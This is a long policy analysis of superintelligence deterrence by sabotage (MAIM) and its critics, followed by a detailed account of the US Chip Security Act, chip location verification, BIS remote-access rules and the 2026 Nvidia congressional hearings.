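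Jason Ross Arnold examines the intelligence problem in more detail in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks that new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model developed for much less than American companies were spending. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack in error, or it might miss a new model design and never respond. A country might also release false information about its progress, and rivals would struggle to tell an agent monitoring a project from one stealing it.

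Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some red lines are too vague to be useful, such as a threat to attack anyone who reaches "artificial general intelligence". Talks between governments could make the line more precise over time.

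But their example covers only part of the problem. If a cyberattack brought down the grid, everyone would know it had happened, and the only doubt would be about the American response. With automated research, the government making the threat may also be unsure whether its rival has done what was forbidden. The threshold for sabotage is loosely defined too. When an interviewer for Lawfare, a national security publication, suggested to Hendrycks that superhuman ability in hacking or bioweapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, he replied that it would depend.

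### Whether there would be time to act

A clear red line is useless if a project can cross it and reach superintelligence before anyone can respond. MIRI calls the start of automated research "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Arnold worries about the most extreme case, in which a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days would end before spies could report it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval at months to years. If it proved shorter, they say, states could use the same inspections and threats to enforce an earlier red line that leaves more margin.

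Delaney points out that MAIM only works if AI progresses within a certain range of speeds. If progress is too fast, the rival finds out too late. If it is too slow, the rival can copy or steal new models as they appear, so no country gains a decisive lead and nobody has a reason to attack. He thinks an interval of months to years would probably leave enough time to respond, though an unexpected breakthrough could still catch a rival unprepared.

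MIRI's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals can observe more easily than research progress. But a state that threatened sabotage over the building of large clusters would be stopping advanced AI development altogether, rather than deterring a bid for dominance, and would give up the benefits of that development, as under the treaty.

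### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers monitor training closely and save copies as they go, so they can restart from the last good copy after an attack. Attacks on hardware have to reach equipment of different types, run by different organisations, before somebody switches off the power. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay a determined country but not stop it. The essay also mentions tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. In the games its author had seen, neither cyberattacks nor air strikes halted development. The essay says there were few such games, and they depended on what the organisers assumed about the technology.

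Michael Mazarr is a strategist at RAND, an American research organisation that works closely with the US government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Sabotage that succeeds only some of the time may not deter a government. Suppose a government values dominance at *G*, sabotage would stop its project with probability *q*, and a failed attempt would leave it worse off by *C* than if it had never tried. If the government cares only about the average outcome, it holds back when *qC* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*. If dominance is worth a hundred times the loss from failure, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter it.

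A state may also lose little by trying and failing. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a country loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or is attacked. The main reasons not to try are then the money already spent and the danger of a wider conflict. Leaders usually dislike large gambles, as MIRI acknowledges, so a less reliable threat might still restrain them. Otherwise the state making the threat has to make failure worse by threatening punishment, which means more dangerous steps on the escalation ladder.

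Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could spread its training over many sites or move it into hardened underground ones. The paper's defenders reply that hiding or protecting a project takes time and money away from research, and that a rival could threaten to attack an underground data centre while it was being built. They also argue that a country that hardened its projects and refused all talks would reveal its intentions, making stronger action easier to justify.

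Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because it could slow a reckless country or push it towards less dangerous methods than a recursion. This is easier to defend than the original claim, but the benefit is smaller, since a threat that only slows the leader leaves its rivals facing the same danger later, probably after both sides have carried out attacks.

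### Whether the threat rewards striking first

In Arnold's account, each government knows that its rival may attack if the rival believes a breakthrough is near, so it may attack first to avoid losing its own project. The rival can foresee this and so has a reason to move sooner still. Mazarr and his colleagues had warned in an earlier essay of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a country which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack, so the threat also gives countries a reason to develop AI faster.

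*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection using game theory. It claims that MAIM produces no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Whether that is true depends on the values assigned to dominance, delay and war, which nobody knows.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the country making the threat can itself be deterred. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might expect them to. This would make a first strike less likely, but it would also make the threat of sabotage, on which MAIM depends, less credible.

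Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger of early or mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. An agreed escalation ladder and regular talks would at least give frightened governments options short of war. This reply is convincing if governments would already attack each other's projects when alarmed enough. Mazarr thinks they are not close to that. He wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could lead governments to fear a sudden defeat they had not been planning for.

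### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear retaliation credible, and ask whether they hold for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Rival AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A launch | Gradual progress, no obvious line |
| Visible in time | Usually | Easy to hide or misjudge |
| Known attacker | Yes | AI-enabled attacks may be hard to trace |
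| Response survives a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
| Response succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain |
| Weapon stays under control | Very likely | The AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja call most comparisons of this kind unhelpful. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it can do harm. The attacker does not need to survive a first strike to do this, and fear of sabotage can restrain a government even if nobody could prove who was responsible. This answers the objections in the rows about tracing an attacker and surviving a first strike, but not those about the trigger, visibility or the chance of success. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney agreed that limited visibility and uncertain results make MAIM less stable than MAD, but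 thought that poor security and the small number of leading data centres made these problems manageable for now.

Mazarr makes a more basic objection. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer comparison than MAD, but that action was one-sided and targeted a country without nuclear weapons.

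### How likely the standoff is, and what RAND proposes instead

Delaney estimates the odds in three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country making threats. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

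These estimates are one analyst's judgements. Adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. Even the favourable outcome is only a substantial delay. Delaney separately considers whether the standoff would last for years, and thinks this depends mainly on whether each side could verify what the other was doing.

RAND researchers have proposed ways of managing the same rivalry without threats of sabotage. Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends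 making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no country gains everything at once. If a recursion produced a sudden lead, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. His advice on data centres is the opposite of the MAIM proposal's. He would disperse, conceal and harden them so that no rival could expect to destroy them. These precautions would also make it harder for a rival to see whether a data centre was being used to bid for dominance.

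## Export controls with compulsory location checks

US legislators have a narrower aim than supporters of a worldwide halt or of deterrence by sabotage. They want to keep the most advanced chips out of China and other rival countries, and to check that chips sold elsewhere stay where the buyer said they would be. By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make these location checks compulsory.

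### The argument for denial and verification

The policy has supporters in both parties. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also back it. Research groups such as the Institute for Progress and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied the gaps in the current controls and the cost of closing them.

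In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast argues for denying advanced chips to China. He says these chips now drive events on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine and influence decisions about nuclear weapons, so the United States should give China no advantage in what he calls an AI arms race. This argument applies to any large stock of chips in China, whatever the owner means to train.

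Keeping chips out of China requires knowing what happens to chips sold elsewhere. An exporter may lawfully ship them to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore, who then sends them on to China. If the Commerce Department cannot tell which buyers do this, it has to trust all of them or restrict whole countries. Supporters say location checks would let the department allow more sales to honest buyers. The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* says the checks could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partner countries.

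The draft would require Commerce to impose the checks by a deadline, but would not require it to loosen export rules in return. Commerce would only have to report each year for a few years on whether the checks justified looser rules. It might also offer faster licensing for chips with stronger protections. A trusted country could therefore accept the checks and still receive no more chips than before.

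President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains the same idea. Moolenaar said the bill would advance the plan "by implementing location verification" and by denying computing power to adversaries. The plan is a policy statement and does not bind exporters. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, noted in mid-July 2026 that the administration had still not taken a public position on the bill.

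### What the Chip Security Act would require

The 2025 draft covers the export categories that already contain advanced AI chips, along with computers built around them. Commerce could narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres, which would spare gaming cards. Before a company exported a covered chip, or moved it on to another country or another user abroad, the chip would need protection by a "chip security mechanism". The draft gives these examples:

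- Auditors periodically visit the approved site or take an inventory of its chips.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, periodically certifies that it can account for every chip. Commerce would accept this only from companies that keep continuous and secure control of the hardware.
- The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, which uses the delay to judge how far away the chip is.
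- Commerce approves another method that can establish location "with significant confidence".

Commerce would decide which of these alternatives was enough. Infobae, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the signal as the hardest option to evade and says CSET found in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest. If both claims are right, Commerce would have little reason to settle for sworn declarations, though it could.

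Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or made at short notice, so an owner with something to hide could prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but this objection doesn't depend on it. MIRI's draft treaty, by comparison, would give a host country only 24 hours' notice.

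Anyone holding an export licence or other authorisation would also have to report promptly to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Exporters would have to report only what they learned, which might be little unless the location check itself supplied the information.

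The draft would allow Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and to require exporters to supply the data. The record would resemble the directory of owners in Shavit's plan, except that it would leave out chips inside the United States and be optional for the government.

Under a clause near its end, the Act does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, which lets somebody disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location hardware in the chip, so software could be enough. The clause does not forbid Commerce to impose such features under other powers.

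### How the bill changed

The July 2025 draft marks its changes to the original bill, and Rehman quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Together they show how the main requirement developed.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Chips must be | "Outfitted with" mechanisms | "Secured by" mechanisms | "Secured by" a mechanism |
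| Visits and inventories named as options | No | Yes | Yes |
| The check must establish | Location | Location | Whether chips went illegally to "destinations of concern" |
| Commerce must consult | No one named | No one named | State, Defense and Energy Departments |

The original wording suggested a mechanism built into the chip or its software, but under the later versions an exporter might comply by having auditors visit. The March text also weakens the duty by adding "to the maximum extent practicable". A method that could tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or China would arguably comply, even if it could not tell which Malaysian data centre the chip was in. A treaty inspector would need more precision, but this fits the rule's purpose of keeping chips out of China.

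Rehman assumes that pressure from industry led to the longer deadlines. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 before requiring any check. Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce would have one year to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the performance of leading clusters kept doubling every nine months, it would grow sixteenfold in those three years.

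Chips already abroad are another difficulty because the requirement takes effect when a chip is exported or changes hands. An owner who keeps chips bought earlier would not have to add location checks to them.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill with little resistance on 26 March 2026. Accounts differ on whether members voted 42–0 or by voice, and the committee's announcement gives no count.

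Supporters of the Chip Security Act then looked for a faster route than a separate vote in each chamber. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, every year for half a century, so legislators often attach other measures to it. In July, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to a package of amendments to the Senate's version. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

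In late November, Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House had passed its version of the defence bill without comparable provisions. The chip bills therefore depended on negotiators from both chambers, who had to agree on a final text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Her sources said the bills had changed very little. The negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

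Eastland describes the surviving requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the final text matches that description, Commerce can still choose between technical tracking and counting chips on site.

### Paying informants

Investigators can also learn about diversion from the people involved. The Senate has unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a BIS reward scheme for informants (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 22 May 2026). An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Fines would fund both the rewards and the running of the programme. The House had not approved the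 bill when Warner's office announced the Senate vote.

This method needs no new technology and could expose chips sold years ago, which the location requirement might miss. But the reward comes from fines the government collects, so an employee of an American supplier has a good chance of being paid, while an employee of a smuggling company with no assets in the United States may get nothing.

### New limits on Southeast Asia

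BIS acted before Congress did. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that BIS issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, as Trump was leaving to meet Xi Jinping in China. In its press release, BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Critics had accused Commerce of failing to stop illegal shipments of Nvidia chips.

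The rule extends the licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. Without reliable location checks, BIS has in effect used the owner's nationality to decide whom to trust.

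Singapore's response supports the argument that verification can keep trade open. Nvidia recorded 22% of its global chip revenue as sales to Singapore, but buyers used only about 1% of the chips there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of these chips went directly to other countries and that his government tracked the ones used in Singapore. He offered to help American officials carry out checks. The two governments agreed to work out arrangements for Singapore's "continued trusted access" to American technology.

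Singapore has helped with such checks before, but they did not remove suspicion. One was an on-site inspection in June 2025 of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. By November 2026, Megaspeed was under criminal investigation in the United States for alleged chip smuggling. The company says it complies with export law.

Location checks would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips stay where they should be. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia. BIS therefore requires exporters to ask who a data centre's customers are, and treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign that exporters must resolve before shipping. Data centres that already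 serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

That threshold, about 750 H100s, allows substantial training. At the speed MIRI's treaty team assumes, 750 H100s would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. BIS chose its threshold to restrict Chinese access to American technology. A data centre can rent larger clusters to customers elsewhere without breaching this part of the rule.

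### Nvidia's tracking requirement and the December hearings

Nvidia had resisted tighter controls for years, and its industry association had called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the bill's requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

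On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. The tool can verify the identity and location of a provider's chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery and created a chief compliance officer post. It said it would support legislation that explicitly authorises the new rules on remote access.

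The announcement supports the claim that at least some form of tracking is practical better than Foster's recollection does. But Nvidia said the tool covered just over 100,000 chips, about half the number in xAI's Colossus cluster in March 2025. The requirement is also a company policy that Nvidia could change. The Chip Security Act would apply to other chipmakers too and give the Commerce Department the final say over which checks were good enough.

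Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began testifying to Congress. He had resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The board reinstated him eleven days later. On 1 December he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session with leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he said that Nvidia obeyed export law and that he did not believe the relationship had compromised national security.

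Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China, which he had previously denied. Meeks said Huang did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. Mast complained that Huang repeatedly said he did not know or could not recall. The committees planned to publish a transcript, but until they do, these accounts come from Huang's questioners.

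The same committees had arranged to question Nvidia's top lawyer on 2 December, and Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee the next day. Scott told him that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott had cleared the chip bills for the defence package shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's public answers could not have influenced that decision.

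### Control over location, not over training

The Chip Security Act would regulate where chips are, but not the models trained on them. An American company could use any number of chips at home to train a model of any size, and so could a company in an approved country if it kept to its licence. The November rule goes somewhat further. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence when remote access is used to train models for Chinese companies. This requirement depends on who will receive the model, and BIS does not judge whether the model is dangerous.

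The government can refuse licences, fine companies or put them on a trade blacklist, and The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Neither the Act nor the rule provides for military action. The penalties work against companies and governments that want American chips or access to the American market. They would have little effect on a cluster of diverted chips already running in China, even if a location check had revealed where it was.

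Foster wants to change this with a stricter bill, which he plans to introduce in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. If the check worked, a diverted chip would become useless even if nobody seized it. The government would then control the use of chips as well as their sale, and could in principle attach other conditions to a licence, such as a limit on training. The 2025 draft's kill-switch clause avoids requiring that kind of control. Democrats are due to take over Congress in January, which makes a hearing more likely for Foster's bill, but Trump could still veto it.

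## The case against compulsory tracking

The main opponents of the Chip Security Act are technology trade associations. They say they share its aim of keeping advanced chips out of China, but they expect compulsory location checks to work badly, create security flaws and drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Some of their objections would apply to any chip-tracking scheme, including one set up by treaty.

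### Whether the checks are ready

In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The SIA, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

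A tracking method that works in a demonstration may fail across hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries, and a company cannot export its chips if it cannot comply with a tracking requirement. TechNet adds that many sensitive data centres are air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), so a remote server cannot signal the chips inside. TechNet wants engineers to agree on a standard before Congress writes one into law.

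Bill Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", which suggests that tracking is feasible. But he is a co-sponsor describing private conversations, and the public evidence is stronger. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that by May 2025 Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system for reporting limited data, including location. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology already existed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its AI chips from theft.

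This evidence answers the objection that tracking is infeasible better than the objection that it is untested. Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, so it has no reason to deceive itself, whereas a regulator needs a check that works even when the owner wants it to fail. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the associations create a Catch-22 by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it as evidence against the technology. A trial on a limited number of exports would resolve this. The bill would let air-gapped sites comply through audits or inventories.

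The direct cost looks small. Researchers at the think tank IAPS estimate that the software update would cost under $1 million. They estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These estimates exclude the staff needed to investigate suspicious results, who may cost more than the servers.

Officials might still learn little from accurate locations. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company.

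Tracking would still tell officials where chips end up, which sellers say they do not know. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, explaining why Nvidia could not follow its products through the supply chain, told senators that smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If he is right, checking the chip itself becomes more useful, because the sales records end before the smuggling happens.

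The associations would prefer more money and staff for BIS and closer work with allied governments. Supporters of tracking agree that BIS lacks money and staff, and AI Frontiers expects it to need more people even with location checks. The proposals complement each other because tracking would help inspectors decide where to look, and BIS would need staff to follow up suspicious signals.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. The case for checking H200s has weakened since BIS relaxed its policy on their sale to China, but it still holds for the most advanced chips.

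### Security and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia made the security argument in its 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, cannot be limited to trusted users, because hackers and hostile states will look for it too. Nvidia's processors run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centres, so an attacker who could switch them off might endanger lives.

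The post compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted calls and data, but the government kept a means of decrypting them for law enforcement. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism. Only one commercial phone included the chip, and support for it in Washington collapsed.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law applies the lesson to the original version of the Chip Security Act. Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who broke the location mechanism might learn where military or government systems are, or use the mechanism to disable them. Old chips would keep any flaw until they were retired.

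Supporters reply that a location check is much less powerful than the Clipper Chip, which had an access mechanism the government could use to read private messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a delay-based check locates a chip to within about 50 miles and shows nothing about the work the chip is doing. Nvidia could add the check through a software update, using channels that already let chips prove their identity to remote customers. Any new software can contain flaws, but a flaw in this check need not let anyone shut a chip down.

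This reply holds for the simplest form of tracking, but less well for what might follow. The Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the relevant clause only avoids requiring them. The original bill also told officials to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work. Foster's first plan, described to Reuters in 2025, combined tracking with a rule that unlicensed chips must not start up, and he intends to propose licensed operation again in 2027. Congress could accept tracking and reject the licensing rule, but opponents have good reason to expect that the rule will be proposed.

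Nvidia's post also accepts that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", an exception on which both sides rely. The Action Fund quotes this line to support tracking but leaves out the word "optional". A check that an owner must run as a condition of buying the chip is not optional, even if the owner controls the software.

### The Chinese regulator and foreign buyers

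In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The regulator demanded documentation, and Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

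The quoted statement names no experts and describes no mechanism, so it is poor evidence of a backdoor. It is better evidence that tracking proposals can damage trust before anyone adopts them. In Transformer's view, the American bill helped prompt the inquiry, although Congress had not passed it. But the Chinese government has its own reasons to discourage dependence on American chips, and might have raised the same suspicions without the bill.

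The argument depends more on buyers in third countries, because the United States wants them to keep buying American chips. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, argues in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. Some allied governments already avoid certain American software. Flynn considers their worries about American technology unfounded, but such worries can still influence what buyers choose.

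Supporters, by contrast, expect the regional restrictions that Washington uses in place of checks to push more buyers towards China. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies told congressional leaders the Act would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". The bill's sponsors similarly promised new markets in a March 2026 letter that Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026) published, but conceded that "no tool is foolproof".

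These are forecasts, and neither side has produced sales figures that tie an order lost or won to tracking. The available numbers say little:

- Nvidia's revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres is near zero, according to a company statement of August 2026 reported in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The United States bars its best chips from China, so this is no measure of how buyers react to tracking.
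- Shares in IREN and Nebius, two overseas cloud companies that Nvidia's new tracking requirement might affect, rose about 9% after the announcement, as Moran (2026) noted in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*. Investors apparently did not expect disaster, but share prices are not chip orders and may have risen for other reasons.

Huang has long argued that export curbs hand the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. That argument is stronger against a sales ban than against tracking, because a ban forces customers to look elsewhere, while those who dislike tracking can still decide whether to accept it for a better product. In 2025 Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind in both quality and scale. But as Chinese chips improve, buyers will give up less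 by refusing to be tracked.

### Privacy, trade secrets and legal authority

A data centre operator may not want competitors to know how many chips it has or which customers use them. Supporters answer that manufacturers already offer tools that collect more revealing information. Records of a chip's power use can show when a company is training a model, while a rough location cannot. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

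The bill does not guarantee that arrangement, because the Commerce Department could keep its own record of chips abroad. That record would show where American-made computing capacity is located outside the United States, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. The original text required Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" only if it later introduced the stronger mechanisms. Congress could address much of the objection by limiting what the department may keep and for how long.

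Flynn is more worried about "workload verification", which means checking what a chip computes. He wrote in Dataquest, before the House committee considered the bill, that its latest version raised the possibility of requiring such checks. Customers would then have to reveal something about their work to a foreign government, and defenders of tracking could no longer reply that it shows only a region.

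The Commerce Department's domestic authority looks fairly secure. US law already gives it broad power to allow or block chip exports, and in March 2026 the bill's lead sponsors asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start on some of its provisions without waiting for Congress. The bill's original wording was vague, however. It required whatever techniques were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. If no remote method was reliable by then, companies might have had to install a weak one or argue that nothing was feasible. Later versions reduce this problem by accepting physical audits.

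The legal authority for tracking is less clear abroad. An American rule can set conditions for a sale, but it cannot exempt a data centre from the laws of the country where it stands. TechNet warns that foreign governments may see remote checks as giving the US government a permanent view into their infrastructure, even if no customer data leaves the data centre. They might respond by requiring locally controlled hardware. Singapore's offer to help with checks suggests that some governments will accept them in return for access to chips. Whether others would do so probably depends on how much they need the chips.

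### Tracking under a treaty

The trade associations raised their sovereignty objection against export rules, but it is stronger against a worldwide treaty. Under the Chip Security Act, a country that distrusts Washington can buy Chinese chips. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, members would also monitor Chinese production and deny chips to states that stayed out. The argument that buyers will switch suppliers would no longer hold, because there would be no other supplier. That would also make it hard for a country to leave the system if it thought the system was being abused.

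Treaty inspectors would also collect more information than export regulators need, including what each cluster was computing. A government with access to their register could in principle use it to hold back a commercial rival, or to find out which companies and countries are most vulnerable to pressure.

How much power the register gives officials depends on what they can do with it. Proposed controls built into chips would let them control the chips directly as well as track them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes a 2024 RAND proposal for chips that perform a limited amount of work under each licence and need a new licence to continue. Whoever issued the licences could stop a company's work by not issuing a new one. Another RAND design would limit the size of the cluster a chip can join by restricting which other chips it can communicate with.

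MIRI concedes the danger of misuse. Under its proposal, the United States and China would share control, which would protect them from each other, but a French or Indian company would have no veto. A treaty could reduce this imbalance by giving other members votes, a right of appeal to independent judges, or automatic permission when officials miss a deadline. Each safeguard would also make it harder to act quickly against a dangerous project, so its value depends on how much warning governments can expect.

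### Nvidia's change of policy

In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, which badly weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible. Infobae reports that when Nvidia launched the software in December 2025, it confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could be used against smuggling. Nvidia now presents the tool as a way to combat diversion.

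The decision also casts some doubt on the prediction that tracking will drive buyers away, since Nvidia would lose more than any other company if it did. But Nvidia announced the policy the day before Congress questioned its chief executive, and may have judged that refusing would do it more harm. Orders over the next year or two will be better evidence.

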